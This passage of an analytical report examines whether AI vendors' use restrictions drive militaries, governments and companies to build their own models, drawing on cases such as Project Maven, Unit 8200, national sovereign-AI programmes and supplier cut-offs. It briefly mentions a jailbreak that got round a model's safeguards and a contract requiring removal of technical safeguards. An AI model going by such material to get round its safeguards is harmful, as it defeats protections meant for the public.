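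The legal preference for commercial products also makes it harder for a US agency to develop its own language model. A use restriction could help the agency justify building one, because a product that forbids the intended use arguably doesn't meet the agency's requirements. This argument would probably fail if even one competent vendor allowed the use. US agencies may therefore stay with vendors partly because of the law, and a government without such a law might behave differently.

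### Who replaced Google on Project Maven

Project Maven is a better test of the critics' claim than DCGS-A or the chatbots, because the vendor refused to continue. Google's contract, which began in late 2017, was for software that labels objects in drone footage. Google told employees that the deal was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives thought it could bring in $250 million a year, according to The Intercept (2019). After several employees resigned and thousands signed a petition, Google announced on June 1, 2018, that it would let the contract expire the following March, which gave the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement.

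Google helped with the transition. Kent Walker, a senior vice president, wrote in an email that The Intercept obtained that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved this company. Google stopped supplying the image-recognition software but expected to keep supplying some of the computing.

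Several companies ended up with parts of the work. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft received about $30 million, starting in 2019, and Amazon about $20 million, starting in 2020, for helping the military identify objects in aerial footage. Palantir built the Maven Smart System. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, says that its first chief, Colonel Drew Cukor, had wanted Google to make "a kind of Google Earth for war". When it became clear that Google wouldn't, he called Palantir, where he already had connections.

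Palantir's replacement for Google's work on Maven grew much larger than the contract Google gave up. The ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in May 2025, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The system reportedly had more than 20,000 users at the time. CSIS estimates that it now has roughly 80,000, by extrapolating from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that the system become a formal programme with its own place in the budget.

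The government took over one part of Maven in 2022, when it made the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, responsible for producing the computer-vision models. This is weak evidence that Google's refusal pushed the Pentagon to develop models in-house, because the change came four years after Google's announcement and was part of a wider reorganisation, and contractors may well do much of the work.

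Google later returned to military work. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that in February 2025 the company dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. In 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose", despite a letter of opposition signed by close to 600 employees. Under the agreement, Google's technology should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that the Pentagon has no enforceable obligation to comply. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that block a lawful use.

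Google gave up its restriction without the Pentagon having to build a rival to Gemini. Nolan's account suggests several reasons, including layoffs that weakened employees' bargaining power and competitors that had already accepted similar terms.

The military develops some autonomous weapons largely by itself. Manson describes Goalkeeper, a ship-launched drone that the Office of Naval Research and others tried to develop essentially in-house with some commercial technology. Another project, Whiplash, turns jet skis into weapons, because the US cannot match China's shipbuilding but makes many jet skis. These projects come close to one of the uses Anthropic refused to allow, but they are not an attempt to escape its restriction. They rely on computer vision, and a Google DeepMind researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and large to run on something like a drone. According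 to Manson, automatic target recognition hasn't yet worked well on the drones.

### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

Israel's military surveillance agency, Unit 8200, built its own language model before a vendor cut off services to it over a use restriction, so the cutoff did not prompt the agency to build the model.

The unit's arrangement with Microsoft dates from late 2021. The unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won his support for giving the unit a separate area within Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. According to *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* (Davies and Abraham, 2025), the unit used this area to store recordings of millions of phone calls that Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank made each day.

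In March 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli outlets revealed that the unit was also making a language model. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reports that the army was still developing the tool and was training it on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations. The Guardian's version, which the Irish Examiner ran as *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, adds that a former military intelligence technologist had partly revealed the project in a public talk and said he had overseen it. Neither account establishes that analysts were using the finished model.

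Unit 8200 was building its model at least six months before Microsoft withdrew any services. The Guardian published its report on the stored calls on August 6, 2025. On August 15, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review and said that its standard terms of service prohibit this type of use. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025) reported that on September 25 Microsoft stopped the unit from using some of its services.

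The most likely reason the unit built its own model is the training data it needed. Public chatbots learn mostly from text on the internet, but the unit wanted a model that understood private conversations, and an intelligence agency would be reluctant to give those to a company for training. The unit may also have foreseen that vendors would one day object to its work. But it was relying on Microsoft to store the same kind of material, so it does not seem to have been avoiding vendors in general.

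The unit apparently turned to another vendor. According to an extract from the Guardian's reporting on the website of the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the calls were in a Microsoft data centre in the Netherlands, and the unit seems to have moved them out of the country within days of the August report. Intelligence sources said it planned to transfer them to Amazon Web Services. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper, so the destination is unconfirmed. If the sources are right, the unit had moved most or all of the data weeks before Microsoft cut it off.

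Microsoft's withdrawal was also partial, covering certain cloud storage and AI services for one unit. Amnesty International notes that, by Microsoft's account, the company still supplies other products to Israel's defence ministry. Recordings are much easier to move than a model that a buyer has built into its daily work. The case is good evidence that a customer can leave a cloud provider quickly, but weaker evidence about how hard it would be to replace a vendor's language model.

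### Open-weight models as the cheap route

CamoGPT shows that a government needs little to run a model without the developer's involvement. Eight people served 75,000 users with models that anyone can download. Hosting alone doesn't remove a model's refusals, though, and even EdgeRunner AI's adapted military model kept nearly all of them.

The Pentagon's May 2026 agreements with Nvidia and Reflection AI could make this route more attractive. Both companies publish open models, though Nvidia is best known for its chips. Agreeing to any lawful use is a smaller concession for an open-model supplier than for OpenAI or Google, because the supplier could hardly enforce limits on the department's own copy.

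An agreement to put a company's AI on classified networks does not mean the AI is in use there. Until the department changes a model's parameters, hosting that model differs little in practice from hosting a closed one.

Palantir went further in June 2026 with a product that it says lets agencies train Nvidia's models and keep the resulting parameters. An agency that did this would have a fully in-house model without paying to train one from scratch. Stronger evidence than Palantir's own description would be an agency that had trained a model this way, obtained security approval and put it into use. Such an agency might still depend on a vendor, if it needed Palantir's software and engineers to retrain the model.

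Nvidia and Palantir have commercial reasons to promote such models whether or not other vendors restrict use, because customers who run their own models need chips and software. If agencies adopt these products in 2027, it will be hard to tell how many did so because of a restriction and how many because the products were convenient.

### The cases side by side

The table sorts the cases by their main trigger, though some had more than one. The Army's reason for developing DCGS-A doesn't fit any of the usual four triggers: a use restriction, secrecy, cost or lock-in.

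| Case | Main trigger | Exit taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Secrecy: commercial tools had not passed security review | Government platform, reportedly using vendors' models | Closed in December 2025 in favour of commercial tools |
| CamoGPT | Secrecy, and a need for Army knowledge | Open-weight models that the Army hosts | Returned to research; still running in January 2026 |
| DCGS-A | Belief that no commercial product would do | Custom development | Army turned to commercial software, partly over cost |
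| Project Maven | Use restriction: Google declined to continue | Other vendors | Palantir became the main supplier |
| Unit 8200's language model | Secrecy, and unusual data | Own model | Under development in March 2025 |
| Unit 8200's stored calls | Use restriction | Another vendor, reportedly | Amazon named as the planned destination; unconfirmed |
| Claude at the Pentagon | Use restriction, and fear of lock-in | Other vendors | About 90% of classified work moved by September 2026 |
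| Nvidia, Reflection and Palantir offers | Lock-in, probably | Open-weight models | Agreements and a product, with little evidence of use |

In all three cases where a vendor's restriction was the main trigger, the buyer turned to other vendors or reportedly planned to. The buyers that ran or built models themselves did so mostly for secrecy or because they had specialised material. This counts against the idea that restrictions usually drive military buyers in-house, but three cases are too few to rule out that they sometimes do. Even if a third of restricted buyers went in-house, the chance of seeing none among three independent cases would be (2/3)³, or about 30%. The three cases also aren't fully independent, since two involve the Pentagon.

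Secret models are also harder to find than contracts. Researchers discovered Microsoft's and Amazon's Maven work in contract records, whereas Unit 8200's model became known partly because a former insider spoke about it publicly. An intelligence agency that adapted an open-weight model after a vendor refused it might leave no public trace. The sample therefore probably undercounts in-house models, and nobody knows by how much.

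In the Maven, Unit 8200 and Claude cases, the buyer could turn to other vendors, so none of the three shows what a buyer does when every vendor refuses. A model built for secrecy can also serve other purposes later. No vendor's restriction led Unit 8200 to build its language model, but once the model works, the unit will find the next vendor's restriction easier to ignore.

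## National model programmes and the reasons for them

The Pentagon could replace Claude because several other American companies wanted its business. A foreign government can be less sure of finding a second vendor, since most of the leading ones are American and a single order from Washington could stop them all from supplying it. This is one of several reasons governments are paying for sovereign models, which are built or controlled within a country so that it does not depend on foreign suppliers. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, counted 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023 (*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View*, 2026). About a third are for models, and most of the rest are for data centres and other computing infrastructure.

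If vendors' use restrictions had caused much of this growth, the second link in the critics' argument would look much stronger than it does from the military cases.

### Four motives

Governments have at least four reasons to fund a model, and official statements often run them together:

1. Language and culture: commercial models may be weak in the country's languages or reflect another country's values.
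2. Industrial policy: the government wants local companies, jobs and skills.
3. Fear of a supply cut: a foreign state might order its companies to stop serving the country.
4. Objection to a vendor's own rules: the government wants to do something that the vendor's policy, contract or safeguards prevent.

Only the fourth motive directly supports the critics' claim. A government with any of the other three would have just as much reason to build a model if every vendor dropped its use restrictions.

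Researchers who list governments' motives mostly leave out the fourth motive. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists security, the economy, culture and autonomy. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible* adds influence over global rules to a similar list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, groups the motives into national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power. CNAS comes closest to the fourth motive when it remarks that most countries want to run and modify a model without depending on a foreign firm's interface "or licensing terms". But these lists probably reflect what governments say in public, and a government that wanted a model for mass surveillance would be unlikely to announce it.

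### A test for causation

Three questions help to establish whether a restriction caused a particular programme:

1. Did the programme begin before the restriction?
2. Do its founding documents mention vendors' terms?
3. Does it cover the uses that vendors forbid?

Usage policies are about as old as commercial language models, so the relevant date for the first question is when a restriction first blocked the buyer, or when another buyer's dispute with a vendor made that seem likely. For most governments, that was September 2025 at the earliest, when Microsoft cut off some services to Unit 8200, and more plausibly early 2026, when the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

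The third question is usually the most informative. A government can foresee a restriction, and it can keep its motives out of official documents, but it would have no reason to build a model to escape a restriction if that model did only what vendors already allow. The answer can change, though, because someone can later adapt a general-purpose model for other work.

### Five programmes

Developers in South Korea's programme come closest to mentioning vendors' terms. The group led by SK Telecom, which developed the model A.X K1, said it wanted to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". It is one of five groups of companies that the science ministry chose in August 2025 to build models from scratch (The Korea Times, *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, 2025). The Korea Times (2025) later reported a budget of around 200 billion won ($136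 million) for chips, data and researchers, and regular eliminations until two teams remain. SK Telecom's group trained A.X K1, which has 519 billion parameters, in about 73 days on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

The ministry said in January 2026 that the developer of an independent model had to train it from scratch, and that the model had to be free of "any external licensing constraints", according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Some teams had just faced accusations of plagiarism for using other developers' code and components. A licence can contain use restrictions, so the rule is some evidence that a government cares about vendors' terms. But the ministry also wanted Korean companies to be able to use the models commercially, and the rule excludes licences that limit sales as well as those that ban military use.

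By August 2026, three teams remained, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). The ministry had eliminated a start-up called Motif, although its model scored 47 on a widely used index of ability, compared with 37, 35 and 31 for the remaining teams' models. Motif objected (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The remaining teams will get 1,000 Nvidia B200 chips (The Asia Business Daily, 2026, *Government*). The ministry will pick the final two at the end of the year (Herald Economy, 2026). According to Money Today (2026), it is also considering a major restructuring because the models are so far behind the world's best.

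The teams' published plans don't include anything that vendors commonly forbid. Ahn and Seo (2026), writing for the Korean site iNews24, report that Upstage will offer its model through a web portal and that SK Telecom will focus on industry and everyday services. But Naver Cloud, which the ministry eliminated in January, agreed in July to develop AI for military command and control with a research centre at Korea University, according to the OECD's *Naver Cloud and Korea University Partner to Develop Military AI Systems* (2026). The agreement suggests military interest in Korean AI, but not that a foreign vendor had refused to help.

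Switzerland's Apertus is a clearer example of a national model that wasn't a response to vendors' use restrictions. Lu and colleagues describe its aims as serving the public interest and strengthening the country's digital sovereignty. The developers released it on September 2, 2025, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, according to *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector. CNAS reports that the Canton of Ticino adapted Apertus to translate confidential documents, and that the adapted model does this better than one of Meta's Llama models. No major vendor forbids translation, so the canton probably used Apertus to keep the documents secret.

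The United Arab Emirates, which produced the Falcon family of open-weight models, has spent far more. It has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI of all kinds, at home and abroad, since early 2024 (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026, *Sovereign by necessity*). It also agreed with the United States on a framework for a vast data centre campus, and in return accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. It would probably not have agreed to these terms if its main aim were to escape conditions set by others.

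India's programme is mostly about language and industry. Singh and Sengupta (2025), in *Sovereign AI*, put the budget of the IndiaAI Mission at 10,000 crore rupees (about $1.14 billion) for computing infrastructure and multilingual tools, including models from the company Sarvam and the Bhashini translation platform. Developers presented a Sarvam model at a summit in Delhi in February 2026, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that Indian organisations already use Sarvam's models in health and education. CNAS counts 11 sovereign AI projects in India, more than in any other country.

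The French military has an agreement with Mistral, a French AI company, and CNAS lists a French defence AI programme among the specialised projects that began to appear in 2025. Of the national programmes, this is the most likely to include uses that American vendors restrict. But a ministry that buys from Mistral has only switched to a domestic vendor, unless it can alter the model itself. France and Germany chose a similar arrangement for their civil services in November 2025. Mistral supplies the models, the German company SAP supplies the business software, and a board of European nationals oversees the system. A French vendor can also restrict how its models are used, but French courts and ministers have much more influence over it than over a company in San Francisco.

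| Programme | Money and models | Under way before 2026? | Vendors' terms among its aims? | Covers forbidden uses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's contest | About $136 million; one model has 688 billion parameters | Yes | Partly, through the rule on licences | Not in published plans |
| Switzerland's Apertus | Public supercomputer; 8 and 70 billion parameters | Yes | No | No |
| UAE's Falcon | Part of a reported $148 billion for AI of all kinds | Yes | No; the UAE accepted US conditions | None known |
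| IndiaAI Mission | About $1.14 billion, including computing | Yes | No | None known |
| France's military and Mistral | Agreement with a domestic vendor | Probably | Unclear | Possibly |

None of the five clearly passes the test, and the wider figures are consistent with this. CNAS recorded 51 new projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026, when the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was in the news. If the dispute had alarmed other governments, the number of new projects would probably have risen, although a few months may be too short to fund one. Governments also don't seem to worry much about licence terms when they choose a model to adapt. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base model, 14 used Llama, which comes with an acceptable use policy from Meta. Governments may assume that Meta can't enforce the policy on their own machines.

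Singapore's SEA-LION is still the clearest case of a vendor's terms affecting a national programme, but the obstacle was Meta's ban on commercial use rather than a ban on dangerous uses.

CNAS reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they worry about losing access to foreign providers. There were 21 such projects by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

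### The American order of June 2026

The worry about losing access to American models was reasonable. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everybody. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes.

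The government's letter gave no details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company said the technique exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the department exempted some trusted partners on June 26 and lifted the limits on June 30.

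The cut lasted less than three weeks but alarmed politicians abroad. Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026) describes renewed calls in Europe for models, computers and data that no foreign government could withdraw. The European Union's head of technology sovereignty called the cut "another wake-up call", according to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*. France's national AI council warned in *Fable 5 & Mythos 5* of a future in which a few actors control a scarce resource. The order mostly confirmed an existing fear. CNAS (2026) had written in February that many countries were already hedging against Washington restricting access.

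However, governments first asked for the models back. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Britain and the EU both sought exemptions. In early July the EU was still hoping to get access to Mythos and was using an OpenAI cybersecurity model in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). So even a complete loss of supply led governments to bargain and use another vendor, at least in the short term. Building a replacement takes years, so nobody can yet tell how many will try.

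### How a government's order differs from a vendor's policy

Unlike a usage policy, which forbids certain uses for all customers, the June order excluded people by nationality, whatever they were doing. A Swiss hospital can comply with a ban on weapons design without changing anything it does, but it could do nothing to satisfy the order. It couldn't negotiate an exception with Anthropic either, because only the US government could grant one.

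The two dangers also have different remedies. Suppose a buyer has two American vendors, and each has a 10% chance of cutting it off in a given year for reasons of its own. If these events are independent, the buyer has a 1% chance of losing both that year. If there is instead a 10% chance of an order covering every American company, a second American vendor doesn't help. The buyer needs a vendor in another country or a copy of a model that it can run itself. The actual order covered one company, so customers who also used OpenAI or Google could keep working.

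Buyers may still respond in the same way to restrictions by vendors and by governments. A model that the buyer controls avoids both, and from abroad it can be hard to tell which kind applies. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Fable returned to foreign users with tighter safeguards, so a government order led to a stricter restriction by the vendor. They also cite reports that other leading developers have let the US government approve the customers for their most advanced systems. Brookings describes foreign diplomats' frustration that Anthropic's early review programme for Mythos was at first open only to US participants. Those diplomats had little reason to care whether the company or the White House made that choice.

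Singh and Sengupta's mathematical model of sovereign AI treats the two dangers alike. A government chooses a degree of openness to foreign technology, O, between 0 for isolation and 1 for full participation. The benefit of openness is g ln(1 + kO), so each further step adds less than the last, and the cost of exposure is pO. If α is the weight on sovereignty and λ is the government's sensitivity to risk, the best choice is:

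O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

With the invented values α = 0.5, g = 1, k = 4 and λp = 0.5, the government chooses an openness of 0.75. If its concern about exposure, λp, rises by half to 0.75, openness falls to about 0.42. The formula has only one term for exposure, so concern caused by a vendor has the same effect as concern caused by a foreign state. This simplification doesn't prove that governments reason this way, but it is probably close to how a cautious minister would think.

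If a government is building its own model because it fears Washington, a vendor would not reassure it by dropping use restrictions. The government may also not object to the vendor's safeguards, which would give it less reason to leave them out of its own model.

### Why a middle-sized state can't replace the best models

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey wrote their August 2026 paper about this kind of exposure. They mention companies' terms of service as one influence on access, but the danger they analyse is a government order. The United States had prepared for such orders in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced export controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models and sorted countries into three tiers, with 18 close allies at the top. The Trump administration withdrew these rules that May, before their main obligations took effect,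 but kept the legal powers behind them and used them in June 2026. According to legal commentators the paper cites, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to a running model. China could restrict its own companies' future models in the same way.

Woodward and Rogoyski think that building an equivalent model, the obvious remedy, is unrealistic for all but a handful of states. The cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 chips, which they treat as the basic unit of frontier training, costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. Isambard-AI, the supercomputer at the centre of Britain's national programme, draws about 5 megawatts. The United States and China have about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI.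 Governments also can't acquire the leading laboratories' accumulated know-how simply by hiring people.

Matching an existing model gets cheaper quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If computing were the only cost, a state could match a $1 billion model for about $350 million after one year and $125 million after two. South Korea divided slightly more than $125 million among five teams. On these rough figures, its whole budget would have paid for one model about two years behind the best.

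Chinese laboratories release open-weight models that are only a few months behind the leading ones. But China is one of the two countries with most of the computing power, so their success is weak evidence that Portugal or Chile could do the same. Such countries can, however, download the Chinese models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that a dependent state keep at least two suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and store an open-weight model on its own machines as a fallback. They estimate that the computing infrastructure for this costs tens of millions to a few hundred million dollars, and that adapting a model to a national language costs under $10 million. The fallback model could still be hard to run or obtain. Kimi K3's developer recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it, and there were reports in July that the US government might restrict access to Chinese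 open-weight models.

They also compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny its GPS signal to others in a crisis, and that possibility helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. This is a good reason to take the supply motive seriously, since allies spent billions to guard against a cutoff that hadn't happened. But a government that can download a slightly worse AI model for free has less need to build its own, and Europe had no equivalent option for satellites.

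Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that they are generalising from a single episode and that their cost estimates are uncertain. But a middle-sized state could keep up with the leaders only if the true costs were a very small fraction of these estimates.

### Where a small local model is good enough

The strongest case for building a modest model is that most government work doesn't need the best one. Working with the agency that runs the official service, Branco and colleagues built a Portuguese chatbot that roughly matched the official commercial one. They were worried about governments using AI services as weapons, and also about privacy and cultural autonomy. Access to the government's web pages raised their 70-billion-parameter model's score on plainly worded questions from 3.53 to 4.14 out of 5. Further training on Portuguese text mattered less, since the original Llama model had scored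 3.29 without the pages. Size still mattered, as an 8-billion-parameter version scored only 2.84 even with the pages.

*Democratizing AI with Small Language Models* (2026) makes a similar argument for small organisations in general. It recommends picking a narrow task, testing several compact models on it, training the best ones further and checking the results topic by topic before using them. This gives an organisation a set of specialised models instead of one model for everything.

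Woodward and Rogoyski would agree with much of this. They accept that a model behind the frontier can review code and sort through security logs, but they call this "a floor, not parity". They disagree with Branco and colleagues mainly about which tasks matter. A cyber agency may need Mythos even though a town hall that answers questions about passports doesn't.

This division of tasks weakens the critics' claim. Governments can most easily replace a vendor for routine services, which vendors don't restrict. A state could therefore have a successful sovereign model and still depend on an American company for the work in dispute.

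The exceptions are uses that vendors forbid but don't require much ability. Anthropic's usage policy bars a police force from asking Claude whom to investigate first, but a much weaker model could answer that question, though perhaps badly. A modest model could also sort intercepted messages by topic. A government could adapt an open-weight model for such uses cheaply and quickly.

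## Large companies that build their own models

Some large companies also replace vendors' models with their own. Their reasons are easier to trace than a defence ministry's because companies advertise their models and prices. A company can't threaten a vendor with the Defense Production Act, but it can buy a stake in the vendor or sell a competing product. Vendors also allow most of what companies want from a model, such as writing code and summarising documents.

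In the best-documented corporate disputes, therefore, vendors limited what a customer could build or stopped supplying a customer that was joining a rival. These disputes were not about safety. They are evidence about dependence, which covers the first two steps in the critics' argument, but not about how companies react to refusals.

### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, and their deal limited what Microsoft could build itself. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that the deal barred Microsoft from doing its own research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person at most mental work. The deal also capped the computing power Microsoft could use to train a model. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the bar on AGI ran until 2030.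 Mustafa Suleyman, who joined Microsoft in 2024 to run its consumer AI unit, called the cap "a big limitation" for a company of its size.

While it lasted, this restriction kept a powerful buyer from building large models, the opposite of what the critics predict. On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms that let Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had reached AGI, limits on computing power would still apply, but these limits were far above what leading models then required. Nine days later, Suleyman announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence".

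He also told Fortune that Microsoft had been working towards "self-sufficiency" in AI for about a year, so the company wanted more independence before the contract fully allowed it. The cap may have strengthened that wish. But Microsoft was also trying to extend its partnership with OpenAI, and it succeeded in October. The new terms give it rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, including their parameters and fine-tuning code. Microsoft announced in April 2026 that its licence would no longer be exclusive but would still run to 2032.

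Few customers have this much protection. Microsoft has little reason to fear that OpenAI will suddenly cut it off before 2032, and its reported reason for building its own models is mainly cost. In June 2026 the company introduced seven MAI models, including its first reasoning model. A month later Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had begun using MAI models for some features in its office software. Bloomberg's source said the company was increasingly worried about the price of the best outside models (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*). It had moved "tens of thousands of prompts" in programs such as Excel and Outlook to its own models, a small fraction of the many millions that Copilot, its AI assistant, handles each week.

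Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, adds a second motive, data residency (keeping data in a particular country or region). She also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's traffic.

When Microsoft was unhappy with the quality of Copilot, it turned to another vendor. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that draws on reporting by The Information. Charles Lamanna, then a senior executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which he says was "heresy" at the time. By October 2026, Copilot was sending each task to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. The Pentagon also ended up with several suppliers, but unlike Microsoft, it had quarrelled with its first one.

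Microsoft's own models have since become more competitive. In November 2026, Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) announced a coding model with 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price, and 96% of the quality of Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price. These are the seller's figures, and a 2% lower score may not mean a 2% loss of value. In the earlier worked example, a very large buyer would do better with its own model than with a rival vendor's at a shortfall of 6.5%, and a 2% loss would be well below that. A company of Microsoft's size also needs an enormous amount of coding, which spreads the cost of training over more use.

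One of the new models is for cybersecurity, where vendors restrict use, so in this case Microsoft might have had a reason to avoid other companies' refusals. But Microsoft advertises the model for defence and emphasises its low price, claiming that it beats GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

### Coding tools that compete with their suppliers

In June 2025, Anthropic sharply reduced direct access to two Claude models for Windsurf, a start-up that makes an AI coding tool. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He said it "would be odd" to sell Claude to OpenAI and that Anthropic was short of computing power. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*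 (2025) notes that nobody had confirmed the purchase and that Windsurf was still independent as far as the public knew. Kaplan did not accuse Windsurf of misusing Claude, so a customer can lose access to a model because of a possible change of ownership, even if it follows the vendor's rules.

Cursor, a larger maker of coding tools, also bought models from its competitors. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* explains that Anthropic and OpenAI offered programmers cheap flat-rate plans, which left Cursor little freedom to set its own prices while it paid them for models. In March 2026 Cursor released Composer 2, a coding model adapted from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The prices below are in dollars per million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), and the scores come from Cursor's own test.

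| Model | Price of input | Price of output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.50 | 15.00 | 63.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 58.2 |

On a test that Cursor chose, Composer 2 came close to GPT-5.4 in quality at a tenth of the price for output. The test probably suits a model that Cursor trained for its own product, but the previous Composer scored only 44.2 on it, so the improvement was large. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor didn't mention Kimi at the launch and confirmed its role only after users noticed references to it. An employee said that the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 and Cursor's own training for the rest, which is a much deeper adaptation than most buyers would attempt. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that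 the company is now training new models from scratch on hardware owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

SpaceX, which also makes the Grok models, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Cursor (2026) said the benefit was access to computing power, which would allow stronger models that cost less to run. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the final day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that the company "cannot be confident" that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it.

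This is the corporate case closest to a dispute over how a customer uses a model. OpenAI says it relies on custom contracts with large partners partly to make sure they use its models safely. But OpenAI and SpaceX are also rivals, and an outsider can't tell how much each reason mattered. Either way, the case differs from the one critics describe, in which a buyer leaves because it dislikes the restrictions. Here the vendor decided to leave because it didn't trust the buyer to obey them.

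Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. It had released Composer 2 five months before OpenAI's announcement. *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Cursor was also already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, though the Pentagon needed far longer than that to replace Claude on classified networks.

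Both cut-offs also show that a buyer's own actions can change its chance of losing a vendor, which the net-value formula treats as fixed. A company that joins a rival, or becomes one by building a good model, gives its vendor a reason to stop supplying it. In the formula's worked example, each additional ten percentage points in the yearly chance of a cut-off costs the buyer $50 million. A partial move in-house can therefore make the remaining purchases less secure, which pushes the company to finish the move. But a defence ministry doesn't sell coding tools, so it can build a model for its own use without threatening its vendor's other business.

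### Chinese-owned companies that Anthropic stopped serving

In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in regions it doesn't serve, such as China. The rule applies wherever the companies operate. The Decoder names ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba as companies it might affect. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can force such companies to share data and help intelligence agencies. It also feared that the companies would speed up their own AI development through distillation, training one model on another's answers. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that Anthropic's leaders wanted to limit Beijing's military and intelligence use of its technology.

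These are security reasons, unlike the ones Kaplan gave for Windsurf. But the rule depends on who owns the customer, so a Chinese-owned company that has lost access must change owners or find another model, even if it promises only to summarise invoices.

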